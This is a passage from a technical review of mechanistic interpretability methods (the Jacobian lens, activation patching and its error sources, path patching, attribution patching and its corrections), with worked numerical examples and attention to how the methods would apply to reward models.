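A further test on GPT-2 came closer to testing the claim, because it scored tokens one to five places ahead and the Jacobian lens's formula averages over later positions. The lens did worse here too, by 8 to 9 nats (a unit of log-probability) at every distance in the small model. But this test still scored the tokens that follow in a particular text, whereas the lens describes what a state would promote across contexts in general. Neither test looked for an unstated intermediate step or changed anything inside the model.

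The GPT-2 results are therefore good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to forecast output, but they provide little evidence about how well it matches interventions. They don't establish whether the lens is useful on small models. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works best. Other researchers have reproduced several of the original findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 prompts.

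### What the average keeps

Two mathematical analyses from later in 2026 disagree about how different a derivative-based lens really is from a regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average later state y as a smooth function of the earlier state h. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

E[∂y/∂h] = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit of y on h. Under these assumptions, the causal and correlational estimates are the same matrix.

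Real transformers violate the assumptions in two ways. First, hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Second, y also depends on the states at other tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues mention when they use the same formula to motivate their template lens. In the example of response length, information about correctness comes from other tokens. A regression assigns length 0.8 points because length and correctness are correlated, while the derivative with respect to length is zero. Making the variables Gaussian would not remove this difference, so the two kinds of lens would remain distinct.

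On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error of their linear approximation shrinks towards the output, which may explain why readings from early layers are so often unintelligible. They also found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the effect that the lens averages. They measured concept recall by counting the combinations of layer and position where the middle step appears among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, recall rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they used only the strongest 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 when they used only the strongest 1%. Filtering to the strongest 20% therefore makes the lens easier to read, but these scores don't show that it predicts interventions any better.

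Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they factor the size of the averaged response exactly:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a nudge along v. The other two factors run from 0 to 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the response points the same way at successive later tokens, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high if it points the same way in different contexts. The formula does not include the variance of the activations along v, which fits the finding that the influential part of a concept can be a small part of the state.

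In tests of the theory on four open language models, the lens's directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Further tests used small transformers trained on an artificial task with three hidden variables, varying one factor at a time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run.

The formula also shows how the lens can disagree with interventions. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises an output by 1 in every context, while a nudge along another raises it by 3 in half of contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effects are 1 and 0, so the lens would give the second direction no weight, even though it would appear three times as important as the first in an intervention on any single input.

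The natural way to carry the Jacobian lens over to a reward model would be to take the average derivative of the score with respect to each layer's state and project each component's output onto that vector. Unlike direct attribution, this would include some of a component's effect through later layers. But if length raises the score of an essay and lowers the score of a reply to a factual question, the two effects could cancel in the average, and the components that track length would look unimportant. Averaging only over similar prompts would reduce the problem. Belrose and colleagues, Li and Janson, and Gurnee and colleagues all ran their tests on language models, so it remains open how well such a lens would rank a reward model's components.

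## Activation patching and its sources of error

Researchers tested the fitted lenses by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the lens predicted the result. Such tests treat the intervention as the standard, but different interventions also give conflicting results. Activation patching, the most common kind, replaces one component's activation with its activation on another input. The researcher chooses the other input, the direction of the swap and the measure of output, and each choice can change which components look important.

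### Three runs and a metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but one component gets its saved activation from the clean run.

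A common metric is LD, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/8. Repeating the patched run for each component gives a ranking of components by effect.

Activation patching's ranking of components depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out components that track the language.

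Even small changes to the contrast can change which heads patching finds. On the "Mary and John" task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once, GPT-2 Small relies on three "name mover" heads that copy this name to the output. Patching found at most one of the three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause. A preference pair is a much broader contrast, since the two responses may differ in accuracy, length and tone at once.

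### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is called denoising because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric, and use AND and OR gates to explain why.

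Suppose a reward model adds 2 points if components A and B both detect a correct answer, and another 2 points if at least one of C and D detects a polite tone. All four components are active for the chosen response, which scores 4, and inactive for the rejected response, which scores 0.

| Component | Noising: fall in the chosen score | Denoising: rise in the rejected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 |
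| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

Noising A breaks the AND gate, but denoising A has no effect while B is still off. Noising C has no effect on the OR gate because D keeps it on, but denoising C alone is enough to restore it. Noising and denoising therefore rank the components in exactly opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −1, and both rankings are correct. A negative correlation between two measures of importance doesn't have to mean that either one failed.

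In real models, a head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. Self-repair also behaves like an OR gate. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed all three name mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role.

Denoising also tends to favour components late in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

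### What to put in a component's place

Noising needs a second input that matches the first. Many researchers instead ablate a component, which means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The usual options are:

- Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation, which uses its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation, which uses its value on another input. The name sometimes covers noising with a matched input too, but Li and Janson call that counterfactual ablation and draw the resampled input at random.
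- Gaussian noise, which researchers add to the activation itself or to the token embeddings at the start of the model.
- Optimal ablation, which uses a constant fitted to do the least damage.

Ablation, which removes a component, and patching, which swaps in its value from another input, measure different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. In that model, the effect of a patch depends on the contrast between two inputs, the effect of an ablation depends on the component's activation on one input, and neither quantity limits the other. A component that outputs 10 on both inputs would have no patching effect, but setting it to zero could severely degrade the model's performance.

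Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is a poor stand-in for "no information". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy. If a component outputs 10 on half of inputs and 12 on the other half, zero ablation removes the shared 10 along with the difference, while mean ablation sets the output to 11 and removes only the difference. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so a head's replacement value could still indicate that a name comes next but not which name.

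Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or give it contradictory information. The best constant does the least average damage of any replacement that is independent of the input, so any damage beyond what that constant causes must come from spoofing.

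By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments. On the "Mary and John" task, for the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss by 11% as much as zero ablation did, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. However, the fitted constant can itself be a value the component never takes. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without the component's information, which is a narrower question than how the model uses it.

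Li and Janson also ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLPs by each method and compared the rankings with those from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Because zero and counterfactual ablation correlate at only 0.59, no readout can agree perfectly with both. But the near-zero and negative correlations that Nadaf found are far lower, so the choice of replacement value probably doesn't fully explain them, unless reward models are much more sensitive to that choice.

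The choice of replacement can also affect whether an experiment detects the components it is meant to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies the backup heads in the same task. The area under the ROC curve, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with the mean.

In ordinary text, resampling also inserts misplaced information when the two sentences differ in structure, because an activation at position 12 reflects the words around that position. Li and Janson found relatively high resample losses on the "Mary and John" task, whose sentences follow several templates, and relatively low ones on a task with a single template. The two responses in a preference pair rarely line up word for word, so patching between them at earlier positions may cause the same error.

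### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting the prompt in denoising. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as one landmark's name with another's.

Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it was hardly visible when they used token replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

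On the "Mary and John" task, the two methods identified different heads. With noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model off-distribution, into internal states that no ordinary input would produce. They looked at the attention of the name mover heads, which on clean prompts gave an average of 0.58 to the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

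Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. The noise must therefore have disrupted something besides the signal from those heads, though they call this evidence tentative. The models they tested are old and have at most 6 billion parameters, but the argument doesn't depend on size, because ordinary use doesn't add random noise to any model's embeddings.

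### Probability and logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also tested the effect of changing only the metric. In the factual-recall task, they calculated the ratio of the MLPs' total effect at the last token of the subject's name to their total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the metric reversed which tokens seemed more important.

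Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. After token replacement, the probability of that name was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022. This was too small to meet the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect, although the head was clearly detectable by logit difference.

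The score gap in a reward model resembles a logit difference, so it mostly avoids this problem. Converting the gap into a Bradley–Terry probability would bring the problem back. Adding 2 points to a gap near 0 changes that probability a lot, but raising the gap from 4 to 6 moves it only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that logit differences can mislead too, because damage to the model can look like partial recovery. On a corrupted prompt, the model strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model makes its predictions less confident overall, which moves the logit difference towards zero. They recommend checking the two logits separately. For a preference pair, the equivalent would be to report both scores as well as the gap.

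### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a total effect, while path patching restricts the new activation to chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the heads in GPT-2 Small that act directly on the output. To measure the direct effect of one head, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save both sets of activations.
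2. They run the original sentence again, giving the head its value from the other version and freezing every other head at its original value. The MLPs and the normalisation respond as usual.
3. They record the change in the logit difference.

This "direct" effect is broader than the one in direct attribution because it includes the head's effect through later MLPs. Two researchers could therefore report different "direct effects" for the same head.

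The method can also trace influence between components. The researcher saves the changed input to a later head, inserts it into a fresh run on the original sentence, and recomputes everything after that head. Wang and colleagues first found the name movers by their direct effect on the output, then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. These heads work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so a search for direct effects on the output could easily miss them.

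Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. A two-layer residual network computes f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x. They give each occurrence of x its own label, one for each path from input to output:

f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

Setting one of the four to its value on another input changes only one path. For example, suppose f_0 doubles its input, f_1 squares its input, and we replace x = 1 with x = 0. The original output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x_1 lowers it by 2, which is the direct effect of f_0. Changing x_3 lowers it by 8, which is the effect of f_0 through f_1. Changing both lowers it by 10, which is the total effect of f_0.

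The effects add up here only because the two paths meet in a plain sum. Changing x_2 alone lowers the output by 5 and changing x_3 alone lowers it by 8, but changing both lowers it by 9 instead of 13, because their paths combine before the result is squared.

Path patching is useful when a later component reads what an earlier one wrote. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the model's output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two, because only the second arrangement has that path.

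### The subspace illusion

A researcher can also patch part of an activation. For a direction v of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

h_new = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. A toy network with three hidden units illustrates this. The first unit equals the input x but is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input. The third equals x and has an output weight of 1, so the network outputs x.

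With an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from 5 into 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. But the third unit, which normally carries x to the output, still equals 1. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

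Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. Patching the direction it found in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference on the "Mary and John" task by 46.7%, but patching that MLP's whole activation increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

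Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that does not affect the name movers' queries, and patching the whole residual state gave a reduction of 123.6%.

The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching one MLP direction could change the recalled fact even when patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues prove that each such patch matches a small edit to the MLP's weights. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

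Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that the test, which removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore, also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is the third unit alone. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the ignored part is removed. They add that the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

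The reply is convincing about that test, but it doesn't explain the contrast between one MLP direction and the whole MLP. Part of the dispute is about what a patch is meant to establish. In the toy network, patching the direction (1, 1, 0) can control the output, but it is misleading as evidence of how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and validating them with evidence beyond their effect on the output.

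### Off-distribution patches

When a researcher patches a whole component, its new activation is one that it takes on some input, but the combination with everything else in the model may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and a patch takes the first coordinate from one state and the second from another. Combining (r, 0) with (0, r) can give (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Unless the natural region is a box aligned with the coordinates, some swap will produce a state outside it.

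They also measured the displacement for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search. All three moved states further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

The displacement can be harmless. It doesn't change the output if later layers are insensitive to its direction, or if they depend only on the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. But Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether a displacement is harmful depends on the claim being made. A displacement that leaves the output unchanged can still change an intermediate layer's activations, which would matter to someone studying that layer.

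Their main example of a harmful displacement is a small network that labels a state A if any of three hidden units is active. Ordinary A states activate the first or second unit, and ordinary B states activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B states changes its label to A, as intended, but it does so by activating the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. Mean ablation could also go wrong in this network. The average of its two ordinary A states activates no unit, so the network would not label it A.

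The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third label, C, to the network, along with a context signal that normally can't produce C below a value of 1. After the patch, any value above 0.75 produces C. A researcher who tested the patch only at lower values would see nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty for methods that search for a direction, to keep patched states close to natural ones. On a synthetic task, the penalty reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. A smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful displacements from harmless ones.

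Patching whole components involves no search or training, but a researcher can still measure how far it moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Google's Gemma 3. The patched states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length, close to the natural variation between inputs. These checks are coarse, since a small move along a normally constant direction would pass both. A comparison across token positions is more persuasive. The displacement was similar at every position, but the interventions had their effect at only one, a pattern that general disruption would not produce. The same checks would be worth running on reward models, since Nadaf warns that patching, and especially zero ablation, can push them off-distribution.

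### What a patching score supports

Suppose noising MLP 20 with its activation from the rejected response reduces the score gap by 40%. The researcher can conclude that 40% of the gap depends on MLP 20 having one value instead of the other, for this pair and with everything downstream free to change. The result could differ if the researcher used another rejected response, replaced the activation with zero, or measured a probability instead of the score gap.

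The researcher can't conclude that MLP 20 supplies 40% of the preference, because patching effects are not shares of a total. In the AND example, noising A and noising B each remove the same 2 points, so their effects add up to twice what the gate contributes. The sum can also be too small. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLPs together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects.

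A component can matter and still get a low patching score if it does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country. Likewise, a component that rewards flattery could score zero on every preference pair in which both responses flatter the user equally. To find it, a researcher would need pairs that differ in flattery and as little else as possible.

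## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Exact patching is slow for anything finer than whole layers. At the speed Nadaf reports, patching all 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter reward model would take 8 hours per preference pair, and patching its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would take about five months. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculated that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

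### Extending the tangent

Let M(a) be the score as a function of one component's activation, a its value in the original run, and a + δ the value from the other input. The exact patching effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of its Taylor series:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the original activation a, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head adds 4σ(s) to the reward, where σ(s) is its attention weight on a correct answer. An earlier component sets s to 6 in the chosen response and to −2 in the rejected one. Patching the rejected value into the chosen response lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, so the reward falls by 3.51. But the weight is saturated at s = 6, where the slope of 4σ(s) is only 0.0099. Multiplying this slope by the change of −8 in s gives an estimate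 of −0.08, about 2% of the true effect.

The estimate works well in the opposite direction. The slope at s = −2 is 0.42, so patching the chosen value into the rejected run has an estimated effect of +3.36, compared with a true effect of +3.51. The same component can therefore look negligible or important depending on which run supplies the gradient. Checking both directions takes only one more backward pass.

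Exact patching measures the total effect and attribution patching approximates it, so any disagreement between them is approximation error, which a better approximation would remove. Direct attribution measures the direct effect instead. If the earlier component in the example writes nothing along w_r, its direct effect is zero, and computing it more precisely would not bring it closer to −3.51.

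### Two kinds of false negative

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested the estimate on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It focuses mainly on false negatives, meaning important components with low estimates. False positives matter less because a researcher can run the actual patch on the top-ranked components and discard those that have little effect.

Saturated attention, as in the example, was one cause of false negatives. An improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this multiplies the weight's true change, −0.878, by 4 and gives the correct effect, −3.51. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

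The other cause was cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP* counters this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to certain prompts.

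Self-repair produces this kind of cancellation. If a later layer fully offsets a component, exact patching finds a total effect of zero, but GradDrop would still assign the component a nonzero effect because it includes an estimate with that layer blocked. Kramár and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy for patching's tendency to underrate such components.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

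Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. They split it into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation, so the first term captures how the slope changes along the patch. The size of the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how quickly H changes. With L₃ estimated at three points along each patch, the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

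H depends on everything between the component and the output. A correction that used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function would take less compute, but Zhang and Wang found that the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. A neuron can be on a nearly straight part of its activation function and still feed an attention layer that responds very nonlinearly.

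Storing the Hessian H would be impractical, since it has nearly 17 million entries for an activation with 4,096. The correction needs only the product Hδ, which a program can compute by taking the gradient's dot product with δ and differentiating the result. Computing this Hessian-vector product made the whole calculation about 2.8 times slower than attribution patching on Pythia-410M.

In the saturated example, the second-order term is −0.31, which moves the estimate from −0.08 to −0.39. This is still far from −3.51, because the slope and curvature at s = 6 are too small to predict the drop that follows. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate in the example is −3.68.

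Their main error measure is the average error over the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows some of their results, in percent. "Names" is the "Mary and John" task, and "years" is the task of giving a year later than one in the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
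| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124M), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

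On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The facts rows are harder to explain. The multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both converge on the exact effect with more steps. On Gemma-2-2B they agree to within 0.1 points, yet both are about 41% off. Curvature probably accounts for only the first 11 points of that error. The rest may have another cause, such as a mismatch between the patch the researchers measured and the one they estimated.

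Gradient estimates are much more accurate for the typical component than for the most important ones. Across all attention heads in four models, the median error was 4% to 7% before correction and about 1% after. But for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 46% before and 16% after. These MLP outputs are the closest match to the components that Nadaf ranked, so uncorrected gradients would be a poor choice for those components.

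A one-step correction to attribution patching barely changed the overall rankings. Kendall's τ between attribution patching and exact patching was between 0.35 and 0.72, and the correction moved it by at most 0.015. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that usually gives smaller values than Spearman's. The gains came from moving a few badly misranked heads closer to their true ranks. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction.

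Zhang and Wang also report that their correction beats AtP* on attention heads in Pythia-410M, with a median error of 1.0% compared with 2.9% for AtP*. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, and their description doesn't match the original. For example, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, while the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AtP* as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

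### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path instead of taking it at one end:

IG = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

Integrated gradients gives the exact patching effect if only one component changes along the path. In practice, researchers average the gradients at a limited number of points. With the same amount of compute, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and did better on two.

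Moving each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately, with ten points per head, requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would take only 1,024 forward passes, so this version is useful for judging other estimates but not as a substitute for patching. Moving all the components together needs only ten passes in total, but the resulting scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with the others.

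*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass by replacing the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, and Φ(x) as a fixed number in activation functions of the form x · Φ(x). Where two signals are multiplied, it gives each half the credit. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

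They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 "Mary and John" prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching was slightly better, at 0.979 against 0.962. RelP was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested and the closest in size to Nadaf's reward models. Its correlations there were 0.62 for MLP outputs and 0.57 for attention outputs, compared with 0.47 and 0.40 for attribution patching.

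Results on larger models are better when the test is whether a selected set of components can reproduce a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting on Llama-3.1-8B, with one backward pass instead of ten. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) trained a ranking of components directly and did better than several gradient methods on a benchmark of this kind. A method can select a good set while estimating individual effects poorly, so these results don't settle which method best predicts patching effects.

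### Deciding what to patch

Zhang and Wang turn their second-order term into a reliability score, its size relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the saturated example, R is about 4, so the score correctly marks the estimate as doubtful even though the one-step correction fails to repair it. They tested how well the score detects bad estimates, meaning those with relative errors above 50%, on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. So about 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16% overall. The score was much more accurate, with areas above 0.97, when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects.

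They recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that on GPT-2 this kept 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. The saving is doubtful, because computing R for a component already requires δᵀHδ, which is all the correction needs. Patching the flagged components exactly makes more sense, because it takes one forward pass per component, which is less compute than a separate Hessian-vector product, and leaves no approximation error.

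Zhang and Wang also describe calculating every component's correction from one joint product, which would take far less computation. Component i's share of a joint product is the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over all components j, so it includes interactions with other components that aren't part of the effect of patching i alone. This correction may be accurate enough for a flag, but the extra terms are another reason to patch before reporting a number.

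A sensible procedure would be:

1. Estimate every component's effect, preferably with gradients from both runs.
2. Patch the components with the largest estimates exactly.
3. Patch the components with high reliability scores, even if their estimates are small.
4. Patch a random sample of the rest to see what the first three steps missed.

Finally, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest undetected effect among them.

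Patching a random sample of components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many estimates on one prompt err in the same direction. They patch a small sample, take the median error, and add it to every unmeasured estimate. With 256 exact patches per layer on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

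Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier. It cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the "Mary and John" task in one model. The extra correction hardly matters for finding the most important neurons on a single prompt, since patching the neurons with the largest estimates already recovered nearly all of the true top ten.

### Untested on reward models

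No published work appears to test attribution patching, AtP*, RelP or the second-order correction on a reward model. Nadaf mentions attribution patching as background, but the library offers only direct attribution and exact patching.

The lack of a softmax after a reward model's score should help gradient estimates. In a test on neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33% when they measured a raw logit and 41% when they measured a log-probability, which includes the softmax. However, the two responses in a preference pair can differ in many ways, so the patches may be large. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested neurons and parts of attention heads, not whole layers.

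Attribution patching on Nadaf's preference pairs would take little compute and could help explain why the rankings disagree. If the gradient estimates matched exact patching but direct attribution did not, the disagreement would come from nearly linear indirect effects, which direct attribution omits. If the gradient estimates also failed to match exact patching, the cause would more likely be saturation or other strong nonlinearity in the later layers.

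## Causal scrubbing and tests of whole circuits

A patching score, whether exact or estimated from gradients, measures the effect of changing one component at a time. Even a complete and accurate list of these scores would not explain a reward model's preference, because it leaves out what each component computes and how the components combine. For example, noising gives a score of zero to each of two redundant flattery detectors, so a researcher who discarded every low-scoring component would lose the behaviour. Direct attribution also misses components that only supply information to later ones.

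Researchers therefore also test many components together. They call a set of components, with the connections between them, a circuit.

### Hypotheses as graphs

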